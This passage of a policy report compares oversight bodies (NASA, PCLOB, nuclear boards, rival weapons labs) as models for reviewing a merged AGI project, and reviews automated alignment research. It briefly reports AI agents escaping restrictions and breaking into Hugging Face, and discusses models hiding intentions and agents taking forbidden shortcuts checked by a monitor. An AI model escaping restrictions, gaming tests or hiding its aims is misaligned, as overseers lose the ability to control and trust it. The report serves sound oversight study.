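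In 2024, by contrast, NASA decided not to bring two astronauts home in Boeing's Starliner capsule, though Boeing thought it could do so safely. The capsule's thrusters had failed on the way to the space station, and NASA made its decision after about eleven weeks of tests and argument. Starliner came back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. NASA had been less careful before the launch, which it allowed even though thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed Starliner flight in 2022. In February 2026 it placed the 2024 flight in its most serious category of mishap, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware.

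Some NASA staff doubt that the reforms are secure. In July 2025 hundreds of current and former employees signed a public letter opposing any change to the technical authorities that was not made for safety reasons. They wrote that a growing culture of silence was a dangerous turn away from the lessons of Columbia.

### Two surveillance programs and two verdicts

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews classified counterterrorism programs, had no members from 2008 until 2012, and its first full-time chairman took office only in May 2013. In early June, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, which showed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The board began its review after the leak, though its members had security clearances and a legal right to see the program.

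In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded, by three votes to two, that the NSA's telephone records program had no adequate basis in law and should end. It had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In July it reported on a second program, under which the NSA collects the messages of foreigners abroad with help from American companies. It judged the core of that program lawful and valuable, but worried about searches for Americans' messages and recommended tighter rules.

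The contrast made the board more credible both to officials who might have dismissed it as hostile to surveillance and to critics who might have called it a rubber stamp. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records in June 2015. The board was not solely responsible, since a panel appointed by President Obama had also criticized the program and a federal appeals court had just ruled it illegal. The law behind the program was also about to expire, so Congress had to vote on it.

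The board was less successful in 2023, when a 3–2 majority wanted to require court approval for searches of the second program's data for information about Americans. Congress renewed the program the next year without that requirement, after a similar proposal failed on a tied vote in the House.

In January 2025 President Trump fired the board's three Democratic members, which left one Republican and no quorum. Two of the three sued. A district judge ruled in May that the dismissals were illegal, but an appeals court suspended his ruling within weeks.

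### Presidential power to dismiss board members

*Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, let Congress bar presidents from dismissing members of certain commissions without a good reason. More than two dozen agencies had this protection, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. In June 2026, the Court overruled almost all of that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

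The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court did not fully define executive power, but that an agency has such power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. Examples include issuing binding regulations, deciding cases and suing people on behalf of the United States.

Neither the nuclear board nor the privacy board does any of these things. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes the surviving part of the 1935 decision, which covers an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A board that only gives advice can reasonably claim to fit that description.

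The claim could easily fail, though. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that when Chief Justice Roberts gave examples of offices without executive power, he named courts and the Federal Reserve. He also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist those agencies upon the President", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The nuclear board advises a cabinet member, and its statute, in the copy published by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023), places it "in the executive branch". The privacy board's members have an even weaker case, because Congress never gave them statutory protection against dismissal.

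The ruling changes little for the Pentagon's test director, whom presidents could already dismiss. Its effect on NASA's technical authorities is less clear, because they work under presidential appointees and the Court did not decide whether a president can directly remove people at that level. The Congressional Research Service adds that the ruling might eventually affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants, who include most of the engineers a safety body would employ.

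Congress could avoid the problem by putting inspectors in its own branch, as it did with GAO. The head of GAO serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Such inspectors could therefore examine an AI project and publish their findings, but could not order it to stop.

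A president who can fire reviewers may need to fire only a few to influence the rest. In June 2025 Trump fired Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) member Christopher Hanson, after Hanson had spoken about the importance of the agency's independence. No president had fired a commissioner before. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear* describes a meeting that summer at which Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, told officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". The remaining commissioners may have disagreed with Cohen, but they knew that Hanson had been fired.

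### What the influential bodies had in common

The record of these four bodies is biased toward failure. The Columbia accident is widely known, but a weapons plant that operates without a fire gets little attention, and nobody can tell whether it would have burned without the board's advice. Starliner landed safely after NASA sent it home empty, so the decision may have saved the two astronauts' lives or may only have delayed their return by nine months. Managers also fix problems before inspections to avoid criticism, and have no reason to credit the inspectors. In fiscal year 2024 the nuclear board sent the department 20 letters about safety problems, most of which the public never heard about.

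Reviewers seem to have done best when the program needed something from them. A shuttle manager needed either the technical authorities' agreement or a decision by the administrator. The Army needed a report from the test office before it could put the Sergeant York into full production. The nuclear board had no such leverage over the Energy Department. Its influence depended on secretaries who thought its advice was useful or feared looking careless in public, and that was enough for most of three decades.

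Depending on the program for money clearly did harm at NASA, but separate funding did not guarantee influence. Congress funds the nuclear board directly, and the department still shut it out of meetings. Access to secrets didn't guarantee influence either. The privacy board could see the whole telephone program but could not end it. Congress could, and the expiry date in the law gave it a reason to decide whether to do so. If an AI project's legal authority expired every year or two, its reviewers would have a similar opportunity, though lawmakers might come to renew that authority by habit.

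Most designs for oversight bodies don't account enough for vacancies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts, which would let the Senate block an agency by refusing to confirm new members. This restrains the president when the agency regulates companies, but it removes a restraint when the agency's job is to criticize the president's own program, because the program continues while an empty board can't criticize it. If the law instead required the board's approval before an AI project could start a large training run, an empty board would stop the project, and the president would have a reason to fill the seats.

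Since January 2025 the administration has weakened three of the four bodies without changing any statute. It fired members of the privacy board, left seats on the nuclear board vacant, and halved the Pentagon's test office. These are recent examples of what Davidson and Hadshar worry about, that leaders could abandon built-in checks. The bodies had lasted for years, some for decades, before this happened. A project to build AGI might not need to run for decades, so checks that held for ten years could be enough. But it would be under far more pressure than a weapons plant, and whoever controlled it would have more to gain by removing the checks.

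### Keeping up with a technology that changes in months

The nuclear board's formal procedure takes at least 75 days if the secretary uses the full normal period to reply, and at least 120 if the board grants the longest extension. The board issued its latest recommendation in January 2024. The privacy board finished its report on telephone records about seven months after the first leak, which was quick for a government inquiry, and Congress took another 16 months to act. By comparison, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three days after escaping their restrictions.

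Overseers who work on site have been much faster. The nuclear board's resident inspectors write to it every week and can raise a problem with a site manager the same day. NASA's technical authorities state their objections at the meeting where managers decide whether to launch. An AI project could copy both arrangements by giving inspectors desks next to the training teams and a vote before each run. The inspectors would still have to understand what they saw. The foam that destroyed Columbia was a familiar problem after more than 100 flights, but a new model may behave in ways nobody has studied.

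Slow reviewers are less of a problem if the program has to wait for them. Starliner could stay docked at the space station for weeks while engineers tested thrusters on the ground, and a trained model can sit unused on a server without getting more dangerous. The pressure to hurry would come from the project's leaders, particularly if they thought China was close behind. The makers of the F-35 got around the test office's slow tests without defying it, by continuing to build jets and calling it low-rate production.

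## Two competing laboratories in one program: the US nuclear weapons case

Some reviewers in the US nuclear weapons program design warheads themselves, unlike the inspectors who visit its plants. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California have designed rival weapons for the same government since the 1950s, and each now checks the other's work. If a merged AI project could copy this arrangement, it might have skilled rivals checking each other's work without needing separate companies.

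### Why Livermore opened

The founders of the second laboratory mainly wanted to build hydrogen bombs faster. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) recounts that the Soviet Union's first atomic test in 1949 and the Korean War led the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller to argue for a second laboratory. Teller thought Los Alamos was not doing enough on the hydrogen bomb.

The main opponents of a second laboratory were the government's scientific advisers on atomic energy, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) reports that in October 1951 they reversed themselves and recommended testing a hydrogen device. But they still opposed a second laboratory, as did Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos. They feared it would waste effort and draw scarce physicists away from Los Alamos. Supporters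 of an AI merger have a similar worry about spreading alignment researchers across several companies.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, at first sided with the opponents. Teller took his case to Congress and the Defense Department, and by the spring of 1952 the commission had given in. Livermore opened that September. Two months later Los Alamos successfully tested a hydrogen device, so it had not needed a rival laboratory to develop one.

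Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, released far less energy than planned, and one left part of its steel tower standing. A hydrogen device called Koon failed in April 1954. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, write that the Koon result showed that another device awaiting its test would not work either, and that device was never tested.

*Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study by a National Academies expert committee, treats these failures as evidence that Livermore was taking a fresh look at weapons design. That is a little generous, since an inexperienced laboratory might have failed with familiar designs too. Anyone who had called the laboratory wasteful could also point to the failures.

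Livermore's designs began to work in 1955, and the laboratory went on to design the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Its supporters could call this proof that the country needed a second laboratory, though Los Alamos might have done as well with the extra money. Sybil Francis's MIT thesis, *Warhead politics*, found that the two laboratories did adopt different strategies despite essentially identical missions.

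The two laboratories competed in more than 50 formal design contests during the Cold War. According to the National Academies, the contests produced warheads that were much smaller and also safer, with explosives less likely to go off by accident. Rivalry inside one program can therefore speed up capability work as well as improve safety. A merged AI project with two competing teams might recreate some of the race that the merger was supposed to end.

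### How the laboratories check each other's weapons

Before 1992, designers could explode a weapon to find out whether it worked, and the United States did this more than a thousand times. The laboratories then reviewed each other's work only occasionally, often after a test had failed. Since the country stopped testing, they have had to judge aging weapons mostly from computer simulations, smaller experiments and old test results.

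Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and physical models. For example, they have had separate equations for how plutonium responds to pressure and heat. If both laboratories predict the same behavior, each has more reason to trust its answer. When they disagree, they look for the cause. According to the National Academies, one such effort settled some long-standing differences about plutonium.

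The most regular check between the two laboratories is the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which their directors and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the weapons program, started in 2008. If Los Alamos is responsible for a warhead, its director chooses questions about the warhead's safety and reliability for a Livermore team to answer. The team simulates the weapon with its own codes and reports directly to the Los Alamos director, bypassing the designers. The designers respond, and the director considers both views in an annual letter on the state of the weapons.

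A 2003 law also requires "red teams" to challenge the designers' assumptions. Their members come from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts. The directors send their letters to the energy and defense secretaries, who must forward them unaltered to the president. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, the laboratories also certify to the president each year that the country does not need to resume underground tests.

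An official in Washington therefore can't quietly rewrite a director's warning. But the director chooses the questions for the other laboratory, and could leave out an awkward one. In 1996 and 1997, two independent teams carried out a more thorough review, each examining the entire design and test history of the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The laboratories then replaced these double reviews with smaller ones that seemed less cumbersome.

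In 2001 Livermore took on refurbishing the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Livermore's staff had to study the whole nuclear design before changing anything, and Los Alamos later reviewed their work. An AI project could similarly have one team take over another's model, though a team that expected to keep the model might become less critical of it.

### What the reviews have caught

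The best-known mistake that one laboratory caught in the other's work concerned a space weapon. In the 1980s Livermore was developing a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to fire X-rays at Soviet missiles. The National Academies report, in a single sentence, that Los Alamos showed the concept was infeasible. Scientists at Los Alamos had reportedly realized that Livermore's instruments made the beam look brighter than it was.

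Some people at Livermore also knew that its claims were too optimistic. Roy Woodruff, who ran its weapons program, drafted letters correcting what Teller had told senior officials, but the laboratory's director would not send them. Woodruff resigned from the post in 1985. Los Alamos did not need the Livermore director's permission to disagree, and it had a reason to examine Livermore's claims closely because the two laboratories were competing for money. The error risked wasting money and misleading policymakers, which is less serious than a hidden flaw that could cause a disaster.

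The clearest example of a caught safety error in the National Academies' study may be a mathematical mistake that Sandia's staff made about a safety signal in a system that arms and fires a warhead. Sandia's own reviews missed it, but a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had never worked on weapons systems found it. Sandia has no full counterpart in the United States, and the National Academies recommended that it use more outside experts.

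Reviews have seldom led to major changes in direction. The National Academies attribute this partly to good work by the designers, who also tend to find their own mistakes while preparing for a review. The Academies looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear examples. That finding is only partly reassuring, because without test explosions an error that both laboratories made could go unnoticed for decades, and the study's examples came largely from the laboratories themselves.

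Public competition can damage the trust that reviewers need. In the 2000s Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting with Pentagon and NNSA officials. Both designs improved, but resentment between the laboratories lasted for years. Some current and former directors told the committee that the annual reviews work well partly because neither laboratory wins or loses.

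The National Academies recommended that rivals in future contests be allowed to answer each other's technical criticisms before presenting their designs to officials. That would probably make scientists more candid, but it would also let two laboratories settle a dispute before anyone else heard about it. The committee also wanted regular contests that ended in a prototype, because the number of people who had designed and tested a weapon was falling toward zero, which would leave reviewers without hands-on experience.

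### Could the first bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, before Los Alamos existed, Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion would release more heat and might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer traveled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, about the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk.

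Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked Teller's work. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found that it relied on unjustified assumptions and that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely. Teller then did further calculations with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin.

Their 1946 report compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone expected. On those pessimistic assumptions, the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at temperatures well beyond the reach of the bombs of the day. The report still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

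The physicists were right, and Bethe's quick correction of Teller shows that colleagues in a secret project can criticize one another effectively. But everyone who checked the calculation belonged to the project. The physicists had done calculations before the first test, but the report is dated a year after it and stayed secret until 1973. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, wrote that when he saw the flash, he instantly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

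A second laboratory might have caught an algebra mistake, but it would have relied on the same sparse data about nitrogen. It would also have worked under the same secrecy, so nobody outside the government could have questioned whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Castle Bravo and the wrong explanation

On March 1, 1954, Los Alamos detonated a hydrogen device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The laboratory's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the device released 15.

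The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged part of the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They expected neutrons to turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert. But fast neutrons can also split lithium-7 and produce tritium, which would have added to the explosion.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Los Alamos knew little about lithium-7 at the time, and its estimate of how readily the reaction occurs rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But modern Los Alamos codes show that lithium-7 contributed little to Bravo's yield. Bates and Chadwick asked Livermore for an independent check, and its codes gave similar results. They suspect a different error, perhaps in the equations that describe how materials behave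 under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

There is no clear evidence that anyone outside the design group reviewed the lithium assumption before the test. Bates and Chadwick do not mention such a review, and they note that few documents explain how the designers resolved the discrepancy afterward. Livermore was 18 months old, and its own hydrogen device failed five weeks later, so it could hardly have helped. Even a reviewer who had noticed the gap in knowledge about lithium-7 would not have corrected the prediction, because that gap, though a real mistake, was not the important one.

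A safety margin probably helped more than a review would have. Kunkle and Ristvet write that the scientists running the test asked the designers for the highest possible yield as well as the most likely one, and learned 11 days before the test that the yield could reach 15 megatons. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already set safe distances for aircraft using his own, even higher limit. Ogle also worked for Los Alamos, but he was responsible for running the test, not for designing the device. His caution may have saved lives, though it did not protect the residents of nearby atolls from the fallout.

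An AI project could likewise ask how much damage a model might do if its safety tests were wrong, and have someone other than the model's builders set the precautions.

### What a merged AI project could copy

Los Alamos and Livermore have always had the same customer and secrecy rules, and their physicists have had similar training. The University of California managed both for more than fifty years. They still remained rivals, with their own directors, computer codes and reputations to defend. A merged AI project could set up two laboratories that trained separate models by different methods and had a legal right to examine each other's training records. Each would then see far more of its rival's work than OpenAI and Anthropic see of each other's. The law could also require each director's safety assessment to reach the president and Congress unaltered.

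Nuclear weapons are easier to review than AI models in some respects. The laboratories can compare their simulations with the results of past explosions, but AI developers have no similar record of models that successfully hid their intentions. A warhead design also changes little over decades, so an annual letter is frequent enough, whereas an AI laboratory might train several new models in a year.

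The two laboratories would also tend to become more alike. Staff and managers now often move between Los Alamos and Livermore, and the government encourages the laboratories to share codes. GAO reports that in 2001 the laboratories began developing a common method that lists the factors most critical to a weapon's performance and measures how close each is to failure. Both laboratories could overlook a factor missing from that list. The National Academies advised directors to watch who sits on review panels so that the laboratories stay independent.

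Keeping both laboratories is expensive. Livermore alone costs roughly $3 billion a year, though that also pays for fusion research and work for other agencies. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, which take a lot of staff time. The National Academies did not estimate the cost of maintaining two independent design teams, but judged that the benefits probably outweigh the extra cost.

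An AI project with two competing laboratories would need extra resources mainly to train a second frontier model. In the earlier example of pooled computing power, training two models would leave the merged project 380 units for other work instead of 440, still well above the separate companies' 200. But the second model could also cause a disaster itself. Under the assumptions of the earlier comparison, two models would be safer than one unreviewed model only if each laboratory caught more than about half of the dangerous flaws that the other had missed.

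The government might also decide it no longer needed both laboratories. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, recommended gradually moving most of Livermore's nuclear weapons work to Los Alamos. President Clinton kept all the laboratories, partly because the country was giving up nuclear tests and would depend more on their judgment. Leaders of an AI project who wanted more computing power for their best model would be more tempted to close the second laboratory. They could justify closing it with the argument Livermore's opponents made in 1951, that there were too few experts for two laboratories.

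## Whether pooling specialists yields more and better safety research

Whether alignment researchers are too scarce to spread across several developers depends on how many there are and where they work.

### How many specialists a merger would pool

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that lists organizations one by one, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The largest frontier developers and some well-known outside groups had these technical staff:

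| Organization | Estimated full-time technical safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Meta | 5 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | 50 |
| METR | 31 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Apollo Research | 19 |

By these figures, the four developers employed only about 15 percent of the field. But the post describes the figures as intuitive guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author kept raising the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher.

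In March, Olson (2026) made her own rough count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes her column, she found about 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI can hardly have gone from 15 safety staff to 200 in a few months, so the two counts must define safety work very differently.

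On either count, a merger would do less to pool specialists than its supporters might hope. If the first count is right, merging the developers would bring together about 90 specialists and leave some 500 outside, unless the project hired them too. If Olson is right, more than half of the developers' specialists already work for one company.

There seems to be no public estimate of how much computing power any frontier developer devotes to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

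Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs took only 9.6 percent of the $5 billion it spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The earlier example of pooled computing power assumed a much larger share, with each of five developers using 60 of its 100 units to train its next model. If each used 10 units instead, a merger would raise the total left for other work by only 9 percent, from 450 to 490 units, rather than more than doubling it. Larger savings would have to come from the experiments that developers run before final training. Some of those are surely near-copies of a rival's experiments, but others test different ideas.

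### Duplication, replication and rival methods

Two teams working on the same problem may duplicate each other's work, as when two companies each spend months writing almost the same software for searching training records. The second team may instead replicate the first team's experiment on a different model to find out whether the result holds. Or the teams may try rival methods, with one reading a model's notes while the other examines its internal activity.

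A merger saves the money spent on duplication without losing anything. But in a budget, all three look like two teams paid to solve one problem, so a manager looking for savings could easily cut the wrong team.

*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplicate research is worthwhile because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but competing firms still tend to do too much of it. The model fits capability work, where the winner can earn a fortune. It fits safety research less well, because companies can benefit from each other's work and so have a reason to do too little of their own.

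The classic case for rival methods comes from Richard Nelson, an economist who studied Air Force projects at the RAND Corporation. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that developing several designs at once is worthwhile when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Early work then reduces the uncertainty, and the Air Force can choose with better information.

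Suppose a project has four possible methods, and a small trial of each takes 1 unit of resources while full development takes 20. Trying and developing one method picked at random takes 21 units, while trying all four and developing the best takes 24. If each method has an independent one-in-three chance of passing its trial, the chance that at least one passes is 80 percent with four trials and 33 percent with one. Trying all four therefore takes 14 percent more resources but makes the project more than twice as likely to find a method worth developing.

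*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that it is worth supporting more approaches when the benefits are larger and when any single approach is less likely to work. Both conditions seem to hold for alignment.

Early trials may not show which AI safety methods work. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes teams that keep several approaches going until they can make a clear choice. A test can show that an aircraft prototype can't fly, but a training method that teaches a model to hide its bad intentions might do very well in an early trial. An AI project would therefore have to keep its rival methods going for longer than Nelson's argument suggests, and perhaps use several on the same model. The 80 percent figure would also be too optimistic if the methods shared weaknesses, as Dung and Mai think many alignment techniques do.

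### Several routes to bomb material

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence that a single project can fund rival methods. In 1942 its scientific leaders were considering five ways to make material for a bomb. Three separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, pushing the gas through porous barriers, or bending the paths of charged atoms with magnets. The other two made plutonium in reactors, one using graphite and the other heavy water.

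The leaders couldn't tell which would work, so they pursued all five. They dropped the centrifuge late that year, kept heavy water as a backup, and built huge plants for the other three. The barrier and magnet plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost roughly $500 million each.

They had passed over a simpler process, which separated uranium isotopes between a hot surface and a cold one. Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy, which President Roosevelt had left out of the bomb project. By the spring of 1944 the Oak Ridge plants were behind schedule. Oppenheimer heard about Abelson's progress and recommended the process to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves had a plant built in a few months for about $16 million. In 1945 it supplied slightly enriched uranium to the two larger plants, which enriched it further for the Hiroshima bomb. The reactors produced the plutonium for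 the Nagasaki bomb.

Both sides can use this history. One leadership funded several expensive methods at once, but it had neglected a useful one that survived because someone else funded it.

Groves also had an easier decision than the leaders of an AI project would. He could measure how much enriched uranium a plant produced, and he was racing Germany, so he cared more about time than money. Leaders racing China would have the same reason to back several ways of making AI more capable, but they would back several ways of making it safe only if they feared a misaligned system about as much as losing the race.

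### When everyone hears the bad news

Pooled researchers also hear about each other's results sooner. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, showed that this can occasionally make a group less likely to reach the right answer.

In his example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment that everyone understands and a new one that might be better or worse. Each uses whichever seems more likely to be better. Only researchers who try the new treatment learn anything about it, so if all four give it up, they will never find out whether they were wrong.

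Researchers A, B, C and D at first put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, so only C and D try it. The new treatment really is better, but both get mildly discouraging results. Such a result turns up 40 percent of the time if the treatment is better and 60 percent of the time if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies a researcher's odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Her own result lowers them to 1.29, a probability of 56 percent. If she also saw C's result, they would fall to 0.86, or 46 percent.

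| Researcher | Belief at the start | If everyone shares results | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If they share their results, all four go back to the old treatment and abandon the better one. If they don't, D carries on and may get more encouraging results next time. Two misleading results in a row happen 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

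A single leadership could do even worse. The four starting beliefs average 49.75 percent, so a director who held that view and put everyone on the likelier treatment would never have tried the new one. A director who followed Nelson's advice would fund both.

Zollman then simulated larger groups of researchers who ran tests and updated their beliefs over many rounds. Groups of ten settled on the better method about 97 percent of the time when each researcher heard from only two neighbors, and about 89 percent of the time when everyone heard from everyone else. The groups that shared less took much longer to settle.

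Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of sharing less mostly disappeared. Zollman had assumed that the old method worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, with each researcher running 1,000 trials per round. With the new method at 51 percent, sharing less improved a ten-person group's chance of being right by under two percentage points, and at 52.5 percent it made no difference. Larger groups also gained little. At Zollman's original success rates, 100 researchers who all shared results with each other reached the right answer 99.12 percent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. When they shared only with neighbors, they reached it every time but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

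So sharing less helps only when a problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the methods are nearly equally good. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now agrees that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when their members saw less of each other's work.

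Alignment research has some features of a hard problem. The field is small, and a method for detecting hidden intentions may look barely better than chance for years. But nobody has shown that alignment research falls in the range where the effect occurs, and Rosenstock and colleagues warn that such models match real research communities only loosely.

They also think there are better remedies than keeping researchers ignorant. A group can include some stubborn people who keep working on an unpopular method, or it can require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone drops a method. A merged project could do both and still share everything. It might do so more readily than separate companies, because a company that explores an unpromising method spends its own time and money while everyone benefits from the discovery. Separate developers can also share results without merging, so the model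 gives little support to either arrangement and more to preventing one early disappointment from deciding what everyone works on.

### Who would join

A merged project would not get every specialist the companies now employ. Some could not get security clearances. A project limited to Americans could also lose many of Google DeepMind's staff, since the company has its headquarters in London. Others would refuse to work for the government or the military. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire.

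If 30 percent of the 373 people in Olson's count could not get a clearance and 10 percent of the rest refused to join, the project would start with about 235 specialists, not many more than the 200 she counted at OpenAI alone. Both percentages are guesses, and a project that hired foreigners or let people work outside the classified area would keep more specialists.

A national emergency might also change researchers' minds about joining. Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Some researchers who had refused to join a company might join a merged project if they believed the merger would make AI safer.

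The people who did join would spend more time coordinating. A team of 20 has 190 possible pairs of colleagues, so five such teams have 950, but a single team of 100 has 4,950. Managers can divide a large team into groups so that most pairs don't need to talk, but then one group may not hear what another has found, which is the problem pooling was supposed to fix.

### Alignment research by AI agents

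Specialists may also become less scarce because AI systems can do some of their work. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described agents working on how to supervise models smarter than people. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) described agents working on a more practical task. They had to find training methods that remove ten known kinds of bad behavior from a model, including deception, sycophancy and complying with jailbreaks.

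For each behavior, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. Another copy of the same model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read one another's results.

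The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 60 to 80 percent therefore closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each behavior, and a method had to improve the score on every test to get more than zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

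The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten behaviors, the top method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. AI agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training. The agents beat the best human method on all seven behaviors the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

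The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic's summary also makes the agents' lead on deception look larger than it was. It compares the 85 percent of the gap that the agents closed with 20 percent for the human proposals. But the 20 percent was an average of six proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best of those six.

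In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive, but the 65 percent was measured with the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet was trying to improve scores on, and the audit covered only the ten behaviors.

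The agents need a test to improve against, so they can't yet replace the specialists who are hardest to find, those who notice new kinds of failure, design tests for them and judge whether the tests measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues didn't study failures that are too rare or too new to have a test, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. If agents take over the routine trials, specialists will have more time to find new failures and design tests, and developers will need more chips to run the trials. The case for a merger would then rest less on scarce specialists and more on scarce computing power.

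### Research by copies of one model

When a thousand agents are copies of one model, their ideas are not independent. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods they proposed were versions of one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent belonged to a single family. The agents could switch when another approach scored better, but Chen and colleagues attribute most of the convergence to the existing literature. Agents from another developer that read the same papers might well converge too.

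Convergence did little visible harm in this study. Runs that explored a wider range of ideas did not get better scores. In a small test on sycophancy, agents closed 23 percent of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17 percent when they could not, though each condition was run only once. This fits what Rosenstock and colleagues found, since sharing should help when researchers can quickly see which method is better. Hidden intentions are much harder to score, so a shared early mistake about them could last.

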